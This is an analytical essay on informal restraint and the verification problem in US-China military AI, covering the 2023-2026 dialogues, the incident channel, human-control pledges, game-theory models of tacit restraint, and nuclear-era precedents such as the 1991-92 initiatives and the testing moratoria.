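# Informal restraint on military AI between the United States and China, and the verification problem behind it

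## What the two governments have agreed so far, and the terms needed to judge it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as identifying objects in drone footage, sorting intelligence reports, judging which threats are real, guiding weapons and breaking into computer networks. The United States and China lead in the underlying technology and also plan for a possible war with each other, so each has reasons to adopt military AI quickly. Each also has reasons to worry about how the other adopts it, because a system that misread a radar track during a standoff over Taiwan would be a problem for both governments.

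As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI between senior officials, have agreed to set up a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents (the incident channel), and have made a few statements that people should stay in charge. They have not signed any limit on military uses of AI, and they have no arrangement for checking whether either side does what its leaders say. Neither government joined a multilateral declaration on military AI earlier in 2026.

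States can hold back in several ways without signing a treaty, so the absence of one does not mean that nothing has happened. But not every friendly statement at a summit counts as restraint, and a few definitions are needed to tell the two apart.

### Forms of restraint

Restraint means not building, deploying or using something that one could, whether or not there is a signed agreement. A country that has no autonomous bombers because its engineers cannot make them is not showing restraint.

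Tacit restraint is restraint that each side maintains because it sees the other doing the same, without a stated agreement. Suppose two navies both keep their patrol ships out of a strait. They have never discussed it, and each would send a ship in within a week if the other did. The arrangement lasts as long as both can see what is in the strait, which suggests that tacit restraint would be harder to maintain for software, because software is harder to observe than ships.

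A political commitment is a government's public but legally non-binding statement of intent. A government that breaks one loses some credibility but faces no legal claim. Governments can make these commitments alone or jointly, and a joint one is stronger because each side has accepted the same words.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misreading without limiting arms. American and Chinese officers already work on maritime measures of this kind. Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two militaries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to review their rules of behaviour for encounters between ships and aircraft. Those rules may well prevent a collision, but they do not require either navy to give up ships.

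A formal agreement is a signed, legally binding text with defined obligations. Treaties carry more legal weight than other forms of agreement, but they are not necessarily more effective. Governments have broken treaties, and they have kept unspoken bargains for decades. A legally binding agreement may also lack a way to check compliance through inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, binds its members but has no inspection system.

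That last point depends on the distinction between monitoring and verification, which news coverage tends to blur. Monitoring is collecting information about what the other side does. Verification is using that information to judge whether the other side keeps an agreement. For example, photographing a shipyard by satellite is monitoring. If a treaty allows a country twelve submarines, using the photograph to conclude that it has launched a thirteenth is verification, which is possible only because the treaty sets a limit. Each country's spies presumably watch the other's military AI already, but this isn't verification because there is no defined obligation to check the information against.

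Almost everything the two governments have said about military AI also refers to human control, the requirement that a person make a given decision. How much that person must know and do is disputed. An officer with four seconds to accept a machine's recommendation is in control under some interpretations, but under others the officer's approval is only a formality.

### The first attempt, 2023 to 2024

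The official record begins in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold formal talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear-weapons laboratories, calls the outcomes "modest".

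Part of the trouble with the Geneva meeting was the makeup of the delegations. The meeting dealt with military applications, but the delegations were "a mismatch", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which handles relations with the United States as a whole, led the Chinese side.

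These choices seem to have followed from what each government thought the meeting was for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to support a shaky relationship, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI.

"Mismatch" probably overstates the contrast. Chhabra and Center both held policy posts, and Geopolitechs lists China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the supporting agencies. Who leads still matters, because a diplomat from the North America desk can promise goodwill but cannot easily answer a question about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tests a targeting system, and has no authority to change that testing.

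In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the 2026 talks began, counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped run it survived the change of administration in Washington. One practical disadvantage of having no signed text is that the Geneva talks could stop without anyone having to withdraw. A president who wants to leave a formal agreement has to withdraw publicly, usually with notice.

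### A restart through the trade talks, 2026

Donald Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" as the main political result. Both governments have used that phrase in their statements since.

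The documents from May contain little about AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's readout, the official summary of a meeting, explicitly mentioned the technology issues between them, although the leaders touched on AI. Geopolitechs reported that news of a dialogue came from Beijing after the visit. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, which draws on Reuters, also says the two leaders decided in May to launch talks between governments on how to govern AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects the views of specialists on science and technology ties, and its introduction refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

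The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September and called it the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first on the trade track and the first under the Trump administration, but the Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, names He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as the two people in charge.

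In 2024 the National Security Council, the State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry handled the dialogue, but it is now run by the officials who negotiate tariffs. This has some advantages, since Bessent and He outrank the people who met in Geneva and meet often. But neither of them commands any forces, and neither Global Times nor UDN mentions a defence official at the September session. The two militaries hold their own meetings, including a fourth round of crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times reports that the military meetings covered miscalculation and encounters at sea and in the air, but it does not list AI among the subjects. Neither government has announced a standing forum between the two countries with military AI as its main business.

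### The two texts of September 2026

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday night. The Korea Times quoted its lines on AI word for word in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the Chinese account, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the next day. The passage on AI in each account is only a few lines long.

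| | White House text, as quoted by The Korea Times | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Its status | the two countries "established" it | they "agreed to establish" it |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
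| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The most visible difference between the two texts is what they call the technology. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI. The Xinhua item doesn't mention this agreement and uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Trump has said he wants the new term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and that all American documents will use it. By that explanation, "super intelligence" is another name for AI, and the two texts are about the same technology.

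The two governments could still disagree about which incidents their alarm covers, because they describe them differently. The American fact sheet uses the term "SI incident", but researchers have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. An American official could therefore try to argue that an embarrassing accident with an ordinary model doesn't count. The Chinese phrase "AI-related incidents" is broader and would make that argument harder. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the words with this in mind.

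The omissions in the two texts matter more than the differences between them. The lines on AI in both texts do not define an incident, list who attends the dialogue, or mention weapons or armed forces. They also set no limits, so there would be nothing to verify even if both sides wanted to. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out on the day that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that no public statement identified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

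Expectations were low before the September session. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day). The published texts do not define that term either.

As defined above, the incident channel will be a confidence-building measure once it exists, and the dialogue might produce measures or commitments, but neither is itself restraint. On 30 September, five days after the summit, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's AI and drone capabilities, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report (Frudd, 2026). The September texts contain no promise that his plan could break.

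The governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. On 28 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Beijing was ready to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue, and in the same answer called for a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026, in Japanese). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments may have a bilateral dialogue because it is about the only format that fits both positions.

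### November 2026: a speech, a summit and a missing meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. As The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". They would also have a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents. He told his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

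Most of that agenda is civilian. Companies test models before release, either on their own initiative or because regulators require it. A column by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the next topic be what developers must do before they put a system on the market, which is also a civilian matter. Talks on these topics could be useful even if they didn't cover weapons.

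The military question surfaced nine days later. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says he listed this among the trip's main achievements. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day, according to Frudd.

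The agreement Bessent described would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the only evidence for it is the US government's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, a principle that concerns AI in general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report comparing the two accounts, found no mention of specific limits on military systems in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary.

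Xi may have agreed to the military version, with Beijing preferring not to publicize it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. The public record does not settle which. It shows an American political commitment about military decisions, which the Treasury secretary delivered on television, and a broader Chinese one about AI as a whole.

The American version is itself inconsistent. Bessent spoke in one sentence of "any military decisions" and said in another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would prohibit a ship's gun that fires by itself at an incoming missile, which the second doesn't cover. The second would also let a commander approve a campaign and leave every strike in it to software. Centrum.cz asks whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation or a commander must confirm each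 attack, and the administration has not answered. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the missing definition matters in practice because the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, he argued, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Their decisions would still involve a person in Bessent's sense.

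Both September texts also promised an exchange. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date and that their teams were settling the agenda and participant list through the trade consultations. On 24 November, Caixin still described the meeting as due that month. By 4 December, no news outlet had reported that the meeting had taken place, and neither government had announced a result.

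A week without an announcement proves little, since the Chinese Commerce Ministry also took several days to announce the September session. It is also unclear whether either side is late. The White House wrote "by November", Xinhua wrote "in November", and UDN reported an understanding that the next round would come in the fourth quarter, which runs to the end of December. The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the meeting between Trump and Xi. If that reading is right, they met the deadline in Shenzhen.

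Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Neither leader has said publicly whether the plan will include military AI.

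## How two rivals can restrain themselves without signing anything

Even if the action plan that Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen sets no limit on military AI, each government could hold back as long as it saw the other doing the same. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons more than once, with mixed results.

### How the pattern starts and what keeps it going

In the earlier example of the two navies and the empty strait, the pattern starts when one navy keeps its ships in port and the other notices. The second navy then has to work out whether an admiral ordered the ships to stay, which would be restraint, or whether they just need new engines. If it decides that the absence is deliberate, and prefers a quiet strait, it keeps its own ships at home too. The first navy sees this and keeps its ships in port. After some months, each expects that sending out a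 patrol would bring the other's ships out too, and that expectation deters them as penalties would under a treaty.

The expectation depends on each side keeping the means to resume. A navy that had scrapped its ships could not threaten to return, so its rival would have less reason to stay away. For this reason, tacit restraint usually does not extend to disarmament.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, called this kind of exchange tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The two sides bargain through their actions, so they have to arrive at the same limit without discussing it. Schelling asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they couldn't communicate with. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. The booth's only advantage over many other places was that each person expected the other to think of it.

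Schelling thought that limits in war work in a similar way, and poison gas in the Second World War was one of his examples. Enemies could settle on "no gas" without discussing it. To settle on "some gas", they would have had to agree on how much, where and against whom, which they could hardly have done just by watching each other. A simple limit also makes a breach obvious. A single gas shell breaks a total ban, but if some gas were allowed, the side that saw the shell would have to judge whether it exceeded the allowance. And once a side has gone slightly over a graded limit, the next amount up looks just as reasonable a place to stop.

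For military AI, "no software gives the order to launch a nuclear weapon" is a simple line, unlike "software may advise commanders, but not too strongly." But it can be hard to tell whether a rival is respecting even a simple line. Soldiers under fire can tell that someone has used gas, but a satellite photograph of a command post doesn't show who or what makes the decisions inside.

### What a delay in noticing does

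The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, puts rough numbers on this. In each round, two governments each choose whether to hold back or arm. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both arm, each gets 1, because both have paid for weapons and neither is ahead. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If there is only one round, arming earns more points whatever the other side does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both arm and get 1, although both could have had 3.

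Repetition can change the result, because a government that cheats now may be worse off later. Suppose each government holds back until it notices the other arming, and then arms for good. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a point next period is worth nine-tenths of a point today. An impatient government has a lower δ, and so does one that expects the contest to end soon.

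A government that always holds back collects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A government that cheats, and whose rival notices after n periods, collects 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one. That adds up to (5 − 4δⁿ)/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δⁿ, which gives the condition

δⁿ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With δ at 0.9, holding back is worth 30 points in total. What cheating is worth depends on how quickly the other side notices:

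| Periods before the other side notices | δⁿ | Total from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | no |
| never notices | 0 | 50.0 | no |

Two rivals can therefore restrain themselves without a signed agreement, but each still has to detect cheating early enough for its response to hurt the other. A software update that lets a drone choose its own targets may leave no outward trace, so it ranks near the bottom of the table unless a spy discovers it.

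The payoff from arming alone also matters. If it were 9 points instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and restraint would already fail at a delay of three periods. Officials who believe that a lead in AI would decide a war are playing a game closer to the 9-point version.

The points are invented, and a government is not a single player with one set of preferences. The condition covers only when restraint can last. It is also stable for both governments to arm forever, and the model does not show how they would get out of that position.

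False alarms make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that each period carries a one-in-twenty chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has armed. That side then arms, the other arms in response, and restraint ends although neither cheated. On average, restraint lasts twenty periods. The value of holding back falls from 30 points to about 24, and because each side now has less to lose, the longest delay that restraint can survive drops from six periods to four.

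A more forgiving rule is to arm in response for a fixed number of periods, then try restraint again. If a country notices its rival's cheating after one period, arming for two periods is enough to make the cheating unprofitable. If it takes three periods to notice, it must arm for five. Slower detection therefore requires longer retaliation, which makes each mistaken retaliation more harmful. Asking the rival for an explanation first does much less harm, which is one reason to have a hotline.

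### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Tactical nuclear weapons are those meant for use on or near a battlefield, such as nuclear artillery shells. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges for the Soviet Union, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were political commitments with no treaty and no inspections. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, written under the George W. Bush administration, credits them with the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals up to that time.

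Both governments had their own reasons for restraint. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 had left Washington unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The American Joint Staff had also concluded that nuclear artillery shells were expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete. Moscow's reasons were much the same, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, which ranks control over the weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus first among them.

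Many of the pledges were all-or-nothing lines of the kind Schelling had in mind. Both sides promised to eliminate all nuclear artillery and to remove every tactical nuclear weapon from surface ships. Yeltsin's additions included promises to eliminate a third of the sea-based tactical weapons and half of the warheads for anti-aircraft missiles. Outsiders could not check these fractions because nobody outside Russia knew the starting numbers. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, estimates of the whole Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons.

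Outsiders could follow some of the movements between countries. In December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to send all Soviet tactical weapons on their soil back to Russia by July 1992, and the Arms Control Association reports that all three did. Each transfer involved a second government that knew whether the weapons had left. The evidence for what happened afterwards in Russian depots consists mostly of statements by Russian officials. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Moscow had not disclosed its progress in eliminating several types of warhead. Two years later a Russian general gave percentages for each service, but still no count that anyone could check.

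The American record has gaps too. The United States pledged to eliminate its entire stock of 850 Lance missile warheads, yet Corin cites official documents showing that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

The number of Russian weapons is still uncertain. In 2026 the US military command responsible for nuclear forces estimated that Russia had "up to 2,000" warheads for theatre weapons, roughly the same category, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). For several years before that, American intelligence gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000.

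The pledges nevertheless lasted for many years, although neither side could verify them, perhaps because cheating would have gained either side very little. Many of the weapons were obsolete and hard to guard. In the game, if arming alone is worth 3.2 points instead of 5, restraint can survive a delay of twenty-two periods. Some critics go further and argue that both governments would have scrapped the weapons anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons had been due for dismantling in any case. The argument fits the American side less well, because Bush's cuts went deeper than his national security adviser and the Joint Chiefs had proposed. They also gave Gorbachev an opening to make similar cuts.

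### Pauses in nuclear testing

Gorbachev's list also included a one-year halt to nuclear tests. An earlier pause began in the autumn of 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a test ban. By early November all three had stopped testing without a binding agreement. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The Soviet Union ended the pause, announcing at the end of August 1961 that it would test again and doing so on 1 September. The United States resumed two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, with a yield of about 50 megatons.

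These explosions were easy to detect because a large test in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. But a test series of that size takes months to prepare, and preparing it doesn't break the pause. The Soviet Union had therefore gained part of its advantage before the first explosion. Small underground tests were harder to detect, and negotiators left underground testing out of the 1963 test-ban treaty.

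The present pause has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China, officially, in 1996. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades.

A signed text does exist in this case. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 particular countries before it takes effect, and nine have not ratified it, including the United States and China, which have both signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The pause in testing therefore depends on political commitments and on what each government expects from the others. Russia's commitment is explicitly conditional. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said in September 2026 that Russia was keeping its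 moratorium but would have to respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a real test, according to *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The CTBTO, which prepares for the treaty, already runs a worldwide network of sensors. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in a CTBTO statement (2026) that the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb was about thirty times as powerful. So other countries would almost certainly notice a test of an ordinary warhead, but they might miss a very small test.

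A dispute in 2026 concerned that range. On 6 February an American official accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Both were so far below the threshold that nobody could confidently assess their cause from those data alone, Floyd said in Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, claimed that China had hidden the test by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock waves.

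Outside analysts could not determine whether China had conducted a nuclear test. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, said that nobody had announced detecting radioactive particles, which would be direct evidence, and found the basis for American confidence unclear. The satellite images in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* neither supported nor disproved the charge. China denies testing and, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, called on the United States to renew its own commitment to the testing moratorium.

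Either China gained something from a hidden test or the United States raised a false alarm, and the public evidence doesn't show which. The accusation came more than five years after the event. At the end of October 2025, Trump had ordered nuclear testing to begin, and the official who accused China mentioned that order immediately before the accusation. Because nobody can confirm or dismiss the charge, it is useful to anyone who already wants to resume testing.

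The pause has nevertheless held so far. Instead of resuming tests, the United States has worked on detecting them, setting off conventional explosives in a cavity about 300 metres under Nevada to imitate a muffled nuclear test. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, says the aim is to better detect the kind of test that Washington accuses China of conducting. The American government has not yet said clearly whether it will resume explosive nuclear tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's report on the experiment, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Better sensors would shorten the delay before anyone noticed a real test and reduce the number of tremors mistaken for one.

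### Limiting conduct instead of hardware

Ulrich Kühn of the University of Hamburg and Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies want to adapt this informal approach to the United States and China, with the 1991–92 initiatives as one model. Their proposal, which they call behavioural arms control, uses informal steps to prevent the actions most likely to escalate a crisis, without limiting the size of either arsenal. For example, they suggest that the two countries discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites early in a crisis, and that governments not hand certain nuclear command decisions to AI without human oversight. They also propose advance notice of missile launches, a confidence-building measure that imposes no limits.

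One argument for a pledge about conduct is that Beijing might accept it. China refuses to start with verifiable limits on its nuclear forces, and a pledge about conduct doesn't require any. The two governments tried such a pledge on commercial hacking in 2015.

Some conduct is also easier to detect than hardware. The operator of a warning satellite knows at once when it goes blind, even if the culprit is unclear, whereas an outsider cannot count the warheads in a closed depot. But other conduct on the list happens inside a headquarters, such as a commander's reliance on a program instead of a person, and a foreign government may find that as hard to observe as a stockpile.

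Another weakness of rules for a crisis, such as a promise to leave satellites alone, is that they get no real test until the crisis comes. The two navies, by contrast, can gain confidence from watching a strait stay empty for years. Once a crisis begins, each side may expect the contest to be over within days. In the game, that means a low δ, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

Kühn and Williams acknowledge several political objections. Someone has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible, and governments outside the American alliance system may suspect that the rules mainly serve Washington. China may also not want any form of bilateral arms control.

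### Acting in parallel

Sheehan (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He recommends "AI safety in parallel", under which each country reduces the risks of its own systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The proposal covers advanced AI in general, not weapons in particular. The two governments would exchange some methods, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and learn roughly what precautions the other takes. Bessent's November agenda, which includes an exchange of practices for testing models before release, is close to this. Sheehan doesn't want safety steps to be traded for looser American controls on chip exports, and he regards binding agreements as a bonus.

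Parallel action is restraint only if a government holds back something it could have deployed. A government that delays a useful weapon because its own tests found faults is showing restraint, but not tacit restraint, because the rival's behaviour played no part in the decision. If it only runs more tests and then deploys everything on schedule, it may be safer, but it hasn't held anything back.

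Restricting access to the most capable models is a borderline case of informal restraint. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* describes both governments as moving to do this, each partly out of fear that the other could use the models to attack its networks. The measures are similar and needed no agreement. But keeping a model from foreign users doesn't limit how a government's own armed forces may use it.

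If each side would have held back anyway, restraint is its better choice whatever the other side does, and neither needs to detect what the other is doing. Their restraint is secure for as long as those interests last, but the rival's behaviour has no influence on it.

Many real decisions probably lie somewhere in between. A hastily built system may also endanger its owner, so arming alone might be worth only 2 points. If the other payoffs stay the same, each government now prefers to hold back if the other does, but still prefers to arm if the other arms. With these numbers, it should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. Information that raises its confidence in the other's restraint from 40 to 60 percent should therefore change its decision, even if neither side promises anything. This supports Sheehan's case for dialogue, since he argues that leaders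 who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume the worst.

Even a government that plans to arm wants its rival to hold back (it gets 2 points instead of 1), so it has a reason to claim that it is being careful. Sheehan accepts that the Americans could not rely on a Chinese official's word that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously". He thinks detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has put serious thought and work into the problem, which is harder to fake than a statement of concern. Such work still doesn't guarantee action, and he allows that the whole approach may not be enough.

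It would help least with an AI weapon that works well. A reliable targeting system could be worth the full 5 points if only one side had it, and a rival that gave up its own version would again need a way to check whether the other had done the same.

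## What vague wording and open-ended talks do for each government, and what they cost

Neither the United States nor China has offered the other a way to check its military AI, and the terms they share, such as "human control", are vague enough that neither has needed to. A government can benefit from being unclear about what it has promised, what its forces can do, and how it would respond to a breach.

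### What a government can leave unclear

Vague wording lets two governments announce an agreement they could not have reached in detail. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent could tell Americans that people would take part in military decisions, while Xi probably conceded nothing new, since he had already urged countries in a July speech to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Both leaders gain from this without having to give their armed forces new orders.

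Vaguer wording also attracts more signatories. In February 2023 the United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version promised human control over all actions critical to using nuclear weapons. American diplomats later removed this promise to avoid putting off other governments, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). By November, 45 other countries had joined, but China had not. Joe Wang, a former State Department official, told the outlet that a non-binding text "gives us some wiggle room".

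Vagueness about capabilities lets a country that is behind hide the size of the gap, and lets one that is ahead avoid explaining how its systems work. If an air force published the error rates of its image-recognition software, for example, an enemy would learn what kinds of cover to use against it. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term. He recommends that the two governments first deepen the principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks.

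China has an obvious reason to want secrecy while it catches up, though Sun does not say that this is its motive. Inspectors who arrived now would document its weaknesses, and a limit agreed now might make some of them permanent. But secrecy also leaves outsiders to guess what China is doing. Many Americans in the field cannot believe that China isn't racing for artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sheehan described their suspicion that China's stress on practical applications might be cover for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". According to Qi (2026) in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, such guesses lead each side to fear falling behind, see the other's new deployments as pressure, and spend more.

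A government may also leave open how it would respond to a breach, which suits leaders who have many ways to retaliate and don't want to commit to any of them. China's Commerce Ministry did something like this in November, when it threatened countermeasures against new American chip rules. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month. American officials therefore had to wonder whether the ban would return.

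An uncertain response can still deter cheating if it is likely enough. In the repeated game with the original payoffs and δ at 0.9, holding back was worth 30 points, while cheating was worth 14 if the rival armed after one period and 50 if it never did. Cheating therefore yields more on average than holding back when the chance of a response is below about 56 percent. If the rival needs three periods to notice, that threshold rises to about 69 percent.

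A vague promise makes retaliation less likely, because a government that cannot say whether its rival broke the promise will find it harder to justify retaliating. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks the two countries can't reach an effective agreement on AI safety unless Beijing fears American reprisals for breaking it.

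### The case for talking without signing

A week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued in *AI Dialogue with China* that the two governments should talk but sign nothing. It said a formal agreement would constrain only the party that obeyed it. This matters little where inspectors can catch cheating, but the institute thinks nobody could tell a compliant AI research programme from one that was breaking the rules. It would therefore settle for crisis channels, voluntary norms and some shared understanding of military AI. It also worried that Treasury officials, who are used to getting results from summits, would let the talks drift into binding commitments.

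Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, also want talks without a treaty, but mainly because they think a negotiation would fail. In their plan, specialists from both governments would meet regularly to describe how they test AI models and reduce the risks, and neither side would owe the other anything in return. They would start with hacking, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. "Red lines" might come later, once the two sides had built some trust.

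Their model is the Lima statement of 2024. In their view, each government had decided for its own reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, neither made its policy depend on the other's, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so.

This is a sensible way to exchange safety methods, but the list, like Bessent's November agenda, leaves out most of what the two armed forces do deliberately. MacCarthy and Schonander don't even want the talks to aim for shared norms, a goal the R Street Institute would accept.

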